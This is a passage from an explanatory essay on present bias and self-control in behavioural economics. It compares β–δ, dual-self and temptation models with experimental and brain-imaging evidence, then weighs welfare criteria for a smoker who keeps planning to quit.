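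The dual-self and β–δ models also make different predictions about deadlines. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's example of the report and the four films, the sophisticated person in the β–δ model writes the report on the second Saturday. In the dual-self model, writing on one of the first three Saturdays reduces utility by 3, 5 or 8 times (1 + λ), because the person misses the film and must use self-control to do so. They have no choice on the last Saturday, so writing then takes no self-control and reduces utility by 13. The first Saturday is always better than the second or third, so the person writes the report on the first Saturday, or on the last if λ is above 10/3. Fudenberg and Levine think the β–δ prediction is artificial, but they knew of no experiment that tested the difference.

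The two models are closely related. Ted O'Donoghue and George Loewenstein pointed out that if the long-run self correctly foresees the effort of future self-control but doesn't care about it, the person behaves exactly like a β–δ discounter. The models therefore differ partly in whether people care today about the effort self-control will take later.

The length of the present is also a problem for both models. Fudenberg and Levine (2012), in *Timing and Self-Control*, found that if the short-run self cares only about the current period, the predictions depend too much on exactly when people make decisions. The problem disappears if the short-run self cares a little about what comes next.

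### When resisting becomes harder

Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin (1999) asked people to memorise a number and then choose between chocolate cake and fruit salad on the way to another room. When the desserts were on the table, 63% of those remembering seven digits chose the cake, compared with 41% of those remembering two. When people saw only photographs of the desserts, the shares were 45% and 42%, a difference that could be due to chance.

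Remembering a longer number could make the cake harder to resist, as the dual-self model suggests, but it doesn't make the cake arrive sooner or taste better. The β–δ model could therefore explain the result only if β fell when people were busy. Fudenberg and Levine accept that this is possible but find it less natural.

The experiment led them to propose that self-control costs rise more than proportionally with the pleasure a person gives up. Suppose broccoli, frozen yoghurt and ice cream have long-run values of 10, 8 and 3 and temptation values of 0, 1 and 3, and that the cost is the square of the difference in temptation between the most tempting dish on the menu and the one eaten. From a menu of broccoli and yoghurt, the person eats the broccoli, which is worth 10 − 1 = 9 against 8 for the yoghurt. If the menu also has ice cream, the broccoli is worth 10 − 9 = 1, the yoghurt 8 − 4 =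 4 and the ice cream 3, so they eat the yoghurt as a compromise. Adding ice cream can't cause this switch in Gul and Pesendorfer's model, where the most tempting dish reduces the value of every choice by the same amount.

Some psychologists explain these results by proposing that self-control uses up a limited resource. Researchers still dispute whether this effect exists and how large it is, so self-control may not generally become harder with use.

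### Paying to remove a temptation one would resist

In *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, Toussaert (2018) looked for people like the one in the table's top row, who would eat the salad but still pay to have the cake removed. In laboratory sessions at New York University, 120 people each wrote down a strange event from their life, and an assistant picked the most entertaining story in each session. Participants then spent 45 minutes watching a four-digit number that changed every second. At five random times, the computer prompted them for the last number they had seen, and they earned $2 for each correct answer. Anyone who read the winning story gave up the pay for one of the five prompts.

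Before this task, people ranked three arrangements: having no access to the story, being certain to see it, and being free to decide during the task. Half the time, the computer let people decide freely regardless of their ranking. Otherwise it assigned one of the arrangements at random, with higher-ranked arrangements more likely. This let Toussaert see what people did when they were free to decide but would have preferred not to be.

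The most common ranking, given by 43 of the 120 people (36%), put no access first, free choice second and certain access last, as in the top row of the table. The share fell to 23% when Toussaert counted only preferences for which people would give up at least a cent or a minute of their time. Only 2.5% put no access first and ranked free choice and certain access equal, as a sophisticated present-biased person who expected to give in would.

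People who are unsure whether they will give in to temptation could rank the menus the same way. In the salad example, a person who expects to eat the salad a quarter of the time and the cake otherwise would also value the full menu at 7. Eddie Dekel and Barton Lipman showed that a model of this kind can reproduce any ranking of menus that Gul and Pesendorfer's model allows. Toussaert therefore also asked people to predict whether someone with their ranking would read the story, and paid them for correct guesses. Only one of the 43 predicted that such a person would read it. Of the 27 who ended up with a free choice, one read it, compared with a quarter of the other people who had the choice.

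The amounts people would pay support the same conclusion. Among the 43, those interested in the story would pay about 20 cents on average to have it removed, compared with 7 cents for those who were not. People who thought they might read it would pay no more than those who were sure they would not. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a link between this doubt and payment, but almost no one gave in, so uncertainty about giving in is an unlikely explanation.

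The evidence is less clear on how much resisting the story hurt their performance. About 52% of people without access answered all five prompts correctly, compared with 32% of those with a free choice. But people who wanted the story removed were more likely to have no access to it, and they may also have been better at the task. After Toussaert adjusted for this, the gap was still 19 percentage points but only marginally significant.

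The evidence for costly self-control is good but comes from one narrow setting. The experiment lasted less than two hours, and Toussaert notes that such a short interval leaves little room for the reversals that researchers see over a week or more. A naive present-biased person would have been indifferent about removing the story and then read it, but only three of the 28 people who were indifferent and had a free choice read it. So the story may not have been tempting enough to cause much present bias. Costly self-control could also explain why the grocery customers who chose commitment were more often those who had kept to their orders, but nobody asked them how hard that had been.

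### Cravings

George Loewenstein argued in 1996 that hunger, thirst, pain and drug cravings focus people's attention on whatever would relieve them and crowd out other goals. He also argued that people underestimate these "visceral" influences when they are not experiencing them. On this account, preferences do change, but because of a change in the person's state rather than the passage of time. The nearness of a reward matters mainly because seeing or smelling it can set off a craving. Shiv and Fedorikhin's results fit this idea, since photographs of cake were no more tempting to people remembering seven digits than to people remembering two.

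If cravings cause present bias, impatience should depend on what people crave and how strongly. Hunger fits this, since its effect on impatience was largest for food in Skrynka and Vincent's study. Stress, however, may not have a similar effect. In *No Effects of Psychosocial Stress on Intertemporal Choice*, Haushofer, Cornelisse and colleagues (2013) put 142 healthy men through a stressful laboratory procedure or a control version, then asked them to make choices either immediately or 20 minutes later. They had expected stress to make the men more impatient or present-biased at first, but found no effect at either time. Stress isn't a craving for anything in particular, so this result is consistent with Loewenstein's theory, but it does not support the idea that any strong feeling makes people favour the present.

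Experiments with drinks test the effect of immediacy more directly. Dean reports that 60% of thirsty people chose juice now over twice as much juice five minutes later. When researchers delayed both drinks by 20 minutes, 30% chose the smaller one. People can't borrow or save squirts of juice, and they have little reason to doubt that the experimenter will deliver the juice within half an hour.

Thirst alone doesn't explain the reversal either, since people were presumably equally thirsty when they answered both questions. Either the prospect of an immediate drink sharpened their thirst, as Loewenstein's theory allows, or they gave extra weight to the present. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because the juice was both available immediately and craved. But people also want to do fewer typing tasks today than later, and those tasks have no smell or taste to provoke a craving,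 so cravings can't be the only cause of present bias.

### Bargaining with one's later selves

Ainslie, whose work with pigeons helped to start the study of reversals, explains self-control without a planner. He thinks that people discount hyperbolically, so their preferences really do change as rewards come near, and that the motives that dominate at different times are like parties to a bargain. A person acting on one motive now cannot force later motives to cooperate, but can consider how today's choice will affect later choices.

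In his theory, people treat today's choice as a precedent. Someone who breaks a diet today has reason to expect to break it tomorrow, so the whole diet is at stake, not just one piece of cake. The hyperbolic discounter with a k of one eighth prefers $100 now to $110 in a week. Suppose they will face the same choice every four weeks, four times in all, and believe they will always choose as they do today. Taking the smaller sum each time is worth about $257 to them today, and waiting each time is worth about $259, so they wait. The later choices favour waiting because both payments are far away, and together they outweigh the temptation of the first.

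Kirby and Guastello (2001) found some support for this idea in experiments with money and pizza, where people chose the larger, later reward more often when they considered a series of similar choices together. Linking choices this way would not affect someone who discounts at a constant rate, because every pair of payments in the series would get the same ranking. It can help a present-biased person in the β–δ model for the same reason it helps a hyperbolic discounter, so these experiments don't show which discount curve is right.

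Ainslie's theory and the limited-resource theory make opposite predictions about what happens after someone resists a temptation. If self-control uses up a resource, a person who has just refused one cake should be more likely to accept the next. If it depends on precedent, as Ainslie argues, refusing the first should make them more confident of refusing later ones, and so more likely to refuse them. A lapse should then make further lapses more likely, which would explain why some people who break a diet once abandon it altogether. Both effects could exist, with tiredness lasting for minutes or hours and the effect of precedent lasting much longer.

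### Two brain systems or one value signal

Fudenberg and Levine also supported their model with brain-imaging evidence. Samuel McClure, Laibson, Loewenstein and Jonathan Cohen (2004) scanned people while they chose between smaller, sooner gift certificates and larger, later ones. Several regions associated with reward, including the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex, were more active when one of the options was immediate. Parts of the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex, which people use for planning and calculation, were about equally active either way. McClure and colleagues concluded that one system responds mainly to immediate rewards and another weighs all rewards, as the parameters β and δ might suggest. *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits*, a 2025 review, describes these as competing "beta regions" and "delta regions".

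In 2007, McClure and colleagues found the same pattern when thirsty people chose between squirts of juice or water a few minutes apart. The reward regions were more active when a drink was available immediately. When the researchers delayed every drink by at least ten minutes, the soonest drink no longer had this effect. This suggests that the present lasts less than ten minutes for a drink, compared with perhaps a few hours for money and work.

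Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher (2007) had people choose between $20 immediately and larger sums later, and worked out each person's discount curve. Activity in the ventral striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex rose and fell with how much the delayed sum was worth to that person. A system that responded only to immediate rewards should not have tracked the value of money weeks or months away. Kable and Glimcher argued that these regions represent the value of all rewards, and that they had been more active for immediate rewards in the earlier study because people valued them more.

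In a 2010 experiment, researchers added a delay to both the earlier and the later payment. People did not generally become more patient, and activity in the brain regions attributed to a separate system for immediate rewards did not depend on whether an immediate reward was available. This is strong evidence against such a system for money. It is weaker evidence about drinks, because people in the money experiment showed little of the preference reversal that the separate system was supposed to explain.

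Later studies have not settled the matter. *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes*, a 2012 review, found no agreement on what each region contributes to choices about time. In *Differences in Discounting Behavior and Brain Responses for Food and Money Reward*, a 2024 study of 28 people, participants discounted food more steeply than money, but each at a constant rate. Choices about money were associated with more activity in the dorsal striatum, a reward region, and in the lateral prefrontal cortex. Choices about food were associated with activity in the temporoparietal junction, which belongs to neither proposed system. The study was small, but one would expect a different pattern if a system for immediate gratification drove choices about food.

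The evidence on differences between people is no clearer. *Mesolimbic dopamine D2 receptors and neural representations of subjective value* (2019) found no significant correlation between how steeply people discounted and how strongly four brain regions tracked the value of rewards, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate link. By contrast, *Prefrontal-Striatal Mechanisms of Behavioral Impulsivity During Consumption of Delayed Real Liquid Rewards* (2021) found that activity in the ventral striatum differed between steep and moderate discounters while they drank liquids they had waited for, but each group had only about 15 people or fewer.

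Even clear evidence on whether the brain has one valuation system or two would not show whether preferences change. A single value signal could jump when a reward becomes immediate, as the β–δ model implies, and two competing systems could still produce choices that a person endorses in advance. Fudenberg and Levine say that their two selves can equally well describe one self whose behaviour depends on two subsystems. Evidence on what people would pay to have a temptation removed, and on whether they would have resisted it anyway, is more informative.

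## Which of the conflicting choices reflects what a person wants

Even if an experiment proved that a person's ranking changes as a reward comes near, it would not show which ranking to use in judging what is good for that person. Economists usually judge outcomes by the person's own choices, but those choices conflict when someone chooses one way in advance and the other way on the day. Rubinstein remarks that economists drew policy conclusions from the β–δ model even though judging welfare is "particularly tricky" in such cases. They often assumed, with some hesitation, that δ alone was the right standard.

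### A smoker who plans to stop tomorrow

Suppose a day's smoking gives someone 6 points of pleasure and relief that day and does 10 points of harm many years later. Let β be 0.5 and δ be 1. Today, the benefit of smoking counts for 6 and the harm for 5, so they smoke. The benefit of smoking tomorrow counts for 3 today and the harm for 5, so they plan to stop tomorrow. When tomorrow comes, the benefit counts for 6 again, so they smoke again.

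In *Present Bias*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) point out that neither a constant discount rate nor sophisticated present bias can explain someone who predicts hundreds of times that they will quit smoking tomorrow. This smoker must be at least partly naive about their own present bias.

Over a 30-day month, a smoker could stop today, stop tomorrow or smoke every day. Almost everyone would say that stopping today is better than smoking all month, and perhaps that it is better than stopping tomorrow. Not all of the criteria economists use to judge welfare support even the first of these judgments.

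### Setting β to 1

In their 1999 paper, O'Donoghue and Rabin judge choices from what they call the long-run perspective. They imagine a day before the first one, when the person has nothing to decide and gives all later days equal weight, which is the same as setting β to 1. Each day of smoking then adds 6 points and takes away 10, so the smoker loses 4 points a day, or 120 over the whole month, and stopping today is the best option.

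The argument assumes that the extra weight on the present is not part of what the person really wants. George Akerlof, writing about procrastination in 1991, treated it as a kind of illusion in which today's burdens look larger than they are. O'Donoghue and Rabin argue more modestly that present bias is meant to describe people who pursue gratification from day to day, and that the long-run perspective is the natural one for judging such behaviour. They prove that, by this standard, even a slight bias can make a naive person lose a great deal by repeatedly postponing an unpleasant task, because the small losses from each delay add up.

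The criterion does not imply that everyone should stop smoking. For someone who valued smoking at 11 points a day, it would be the better choice even with β set to 1. O'Donoghue and Rabin think people differ in how much they smoke mainly because of tastes, prices and the peer pressure they faced when young, and much less because of present bias.

### Asking the person on every day

Another criterion treats the person on each day as a separate self, and counts one course of action as better than another only if at least one self gains and none loses. All 30 selves prefer stopping today to smoking all month. Today's self values the month of smoking at 6 + 0.5 × 174 − 0.5 × 300, or −57 points, and the later selves value it even less.

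The selves disagree about whether to stop smoking today or tomorrow. Today's self gains 1 point from one more day of smoking, while each of the other 29 loses 5, because for them the pleasure is over and the harm is still to come. The criterion can't rank the two options, since today's self would lose by stopping today and the others would lose by waiting. O'Donoghue and Rabin reject the criterion for this reason, though they say it often agrees with the long-run criterion.

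The usual version of this criterion also assumes that each self cares only about the present and the future. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) shows that this assumption leads to an absurd result. If someone saves everything they have until the last day of their life and consumes it then, the criterion can't rank any other plan higher, even if the person has no present bias, because any change would leave the last self worse off.

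### Counting every choice that was not misinformed

Bernheim and Rangel try to rank a person's options without making any claim about selves or true preferences. They count one option as better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the person sometimes chooses each over the other, Bernheim and Rangel don't rank the two.

The smoker would stop if offered a binding choice this morning between stopping today and smoking all month. But if they decide day by day, they smoke all month, although they could stop at any time. The approach therefore can't rank these two options, even though all 30 selves agree about them.

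Bernheim and Rangel show that their standard is demanding when applied to β–δ discounters who foresee their own choices. Plan A is better than plan B only if A, discounted by βδ for every period of delay, is still worth more than B under the ordinary β–δ formula. With a β of 0.95 and periods of one day, a benefit 90 days away in plan A would keep less than 1% of its value. They accept that the standard may settle questions about short delays but not about saving for retirement.

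Bernheim and Rangel object to letting the smoker decide which of their choices should count. The smoker would have to decide this before the moment of temptation, when they are already inclined to favour the plan, so the decision can't show whether choices made in advance are better than choices made on the day. Bernheim and Rangel also don't think we can go by the majority of the smoker's choices. On most days the smoker wants to skip any given day's cigarettes, but the smoker may decide whether to light up far more often than they make plans. People may also understand their needs best when those needs are immediate.

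Bernheim and Rangel allow economists to disregard a choice if there is independent evidence that the person misunderstood the options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes look only to the left before stepping into the road because they expect traffic from that side, not because they want to be hit by a car. Bernheim and Rangel make a similar argument about addiction, citing evidence that repeated use of a drug disrupts the brain system that learns which cues predict rewards, so that it misjudges rewards when cues linked to the drug are present. If such cues trigger all the smoker's cigarettes, only choices made away from them should count, and stopping today is best. This conclusion depends on the neuroscience of addiction, so it would not apply to someone who keeps putting off a tax return.

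They also consider counting only choices that settle a whole plan at once. For ordinary spending decisions, they prove that this favours the plan the person prefers at the first moment considered, so the result depends heavily on where we start. If we start this morning, the smoker should smoke today and stop tomorrow, because after today nobody can choose whether to smoke today. If we start yesterday, the same reasoning puts the last cigarette yesterday. If we start from O'Donoghue and Rabin's imaginary day, when there is nothing to smoke, we get the long-run criterion.

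### Denying that there is a ranking to find

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, reject the idea that a consistent preference lies behind people's conflicting choices. They argue that many economists picture a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell and try to work out what it would choose without the shell, but don't explain how the agent reasons or why its reasoning should produce a complete and consistent ranking of options.

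Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's main example is a cafeteria customer called Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of the counter. They imagine a "SuperReasoner" who has Joe's feelings but also perfect information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give and how much the fruit would improve his health, but there is no known way to calculate a single correct choice from these facts. If reasoning leaves the matter open, SuperReasoner makes no mistake by taking whichever is at the front.

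By this argument, a smoker could know everything about cigarettes and still have no settled view on whether relief this morning matters more than illness in 30 years. Assigning points to the two, as the example does, assumes that they have fixed values on a common scale, which Infante and colleagues dispute.

They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity. They also say that it is "perhaps reasonable" to use a model of two competing systems for drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit. That description fits our smoker fairly well, so their objection is stronger for people who hesitate between cake and fruit than for people who have been trying to give something up for years.

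Others have defended the search for a consistent preference. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. On the structural view, economists can look for a coherent set of preferences without supposing that an inner agent already holds it. But if several coherent sets fit the smoker's attitudes equally well, this approach doesn't determine which to use.

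Sugden's alternative, the opportunity criterion, values people's freedom to choose regardless of the preferences behind their choices. Collins, in *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*, describes this as part of an attempt to base economics on agreements between people instead of on total welfare. A ban on cigarettes would take an option away from the smoker, while a clinic that helps people quit would add one. The criterion is less helpful with a contract that the smoker wants to sign tonight and will want to escape tomorrow, because the contract gives them an option now by removing one later.

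| Approach | Stop today or smoke all month? | Stop today or stop tomorrow? |
|---|---|---|
| Set β to 1 | Stop today | Stop today |
| No self may lose | Stop today | No verdict |
| Count every choice | No verdict | No verdict |
| Ignore choices made near smoking cues | Stop today | Stop today |
| Count only whole plans, starting today | Stop today | Stop tomorrow |
| No hidden ranking to recover | No verdict | No verdict |

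*The better option for the smoker under each approach. The fourth row assumes that cues trigger every cigarette.*

### Whether nearness is a reason

Joe's choices look arbitrary because the position of a cake is no reason to eat it. Philosophers have asked whether the nearness of a pleasure is a better reason. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines someone who cares equally about everything in the next year and half as much about everything after that. He thinks this is irrational because the line is arbitrary. The smoker's β of 0.5 draws a similar line at the end of the present. In *Time Biases* (2018), Meghan Sullivan argues more generally that rational people do not care less about an event merely because it is further in the future.

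Parfit also suggested that people may have reason to care less about their distant future, because the memories, intentions and traits that connect them to their later selves weaken over time. This might justify giving less weight to an illness in 30 years, but it can't justify a sharp drop between today and tomorrow, because people are connected to themselves tomorrow almost as closely as to themselves this evening. If the argument works, it supports a δ below 1 more than a β below 1.

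Sullivan's view is stricter than O'Donoghue and Rabin's long-run criterion. With a yearly δ of 0.95, harm 30 years away counts for only about a fifth of its full value. A smoker who knowingly accepts that harm is making a mistake on Sullivan's view, but not by the long-run criterion. But both philosophers' arguments concern what a person ought to want, and the smoker might agree that their craving is irrational and still really want the cigarette.

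### What people say about their own choices

Many people say they agree with their plans. Most of the Indiana payday borrowers wanted extra motivation to stay out of debt, and some of the Indian data-entry workers chose to be held to a target. But these people were thinking about future loans and work, so Bernheim and Rangel's objection applies to them too.

A more direct method is to show people that their choices conflict and ask what they want to change. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck did this for choices about risk in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). Participants first said which rules of consistent choice they wanted to follow, then chose between lotteries, and could reconsider when their choices broke a rule they had endorsed. Many changed their choices to fit the rules, which suggests that people regard some of their inconsistent choices as mistakes. But a smoker who agrees that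 they should be consistent could either quit or stop planning to quit.

Another approach is to ask how people feel under different policies. Jonathan Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan, in *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?* (2005), compared happiness surveys from the United States and Canada with changes in cigarette taxes. They found that people who were likely to smoke became happier when the taxes rose. A time-consistent smoker should be worse off when cigarettes cost more, so this result supports the view that many smokers would be better off smoking less.

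Reported happiness is an imperfect guide, though. Infante and colleagues note that people's answers about how satisfied they are depend on what they are thinking about at the time, and Bernheim argues that measuring well-being directly raises serious conceptual difficulties. The tax result is still useful because it doesn't rely on choices made before the moment of temptation, so it avoids the objection to commitment.

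### How the cause changes the judgement

All these criteria assume the smoker's ranking changed because the cigarette was near. If something else caused the reversal, the judgement may be different.

Suppose the smoker learns overnight that a parent is seriously ill, and stopping will be much harder this week than they expected. They then choose to smoke knowing something they didn't know when they made the plan, and holding them to the plan could harm them. The plan can also be the worse guide to what they want if it rests on a mistaken forecast. If a day without cigarettes always turns out to be twice as unpleasant as the smoker expects, smoking is worth 12 points that day against 10 points of harm. Even someone with a β of 1 would smoke if they knew this.

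If the smoker planned to buy nicotine patches the next day but then had to spend the money on rent, neither decision is necessarily a mistake. They still want to stop but can't afford the patches. A grant or a cheap loan would help them, while a penalty for failing to stop would leave them with even less money.

When people misjudge distant outcomes, their later choice isn't always better than their earlier one. In Gabaix and Laibson's example, a driver sees a pothole more clearly as it gets closer, so the later choice is the better one. A smoker about to light a cigarette can picture the relief clearly, but the illness is decades away and hard to imagine. Their choice to smoke may be no better informed about the harm than the plan they made last night not to smoke. The best guide to what they want would be what they choose after someone has helped them understand that harm.

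If temptation is the cause, as in Gul and Pesendorfer's model, the smoker's two choices may not conflict. In the evening, the smoker wishes there were no cigarettes in the house, but thinks that if there are, smoking one will be better than fighting the urge all day. Removing the cigarettes would therefore make the smoker better off, but making them resist with the packet on the table would make them worse off. Under the long-run criterion, applied only to the pleasure and harm of smoking, stopping would be better in both situations, because the criterion leaves out the effort of resisting.
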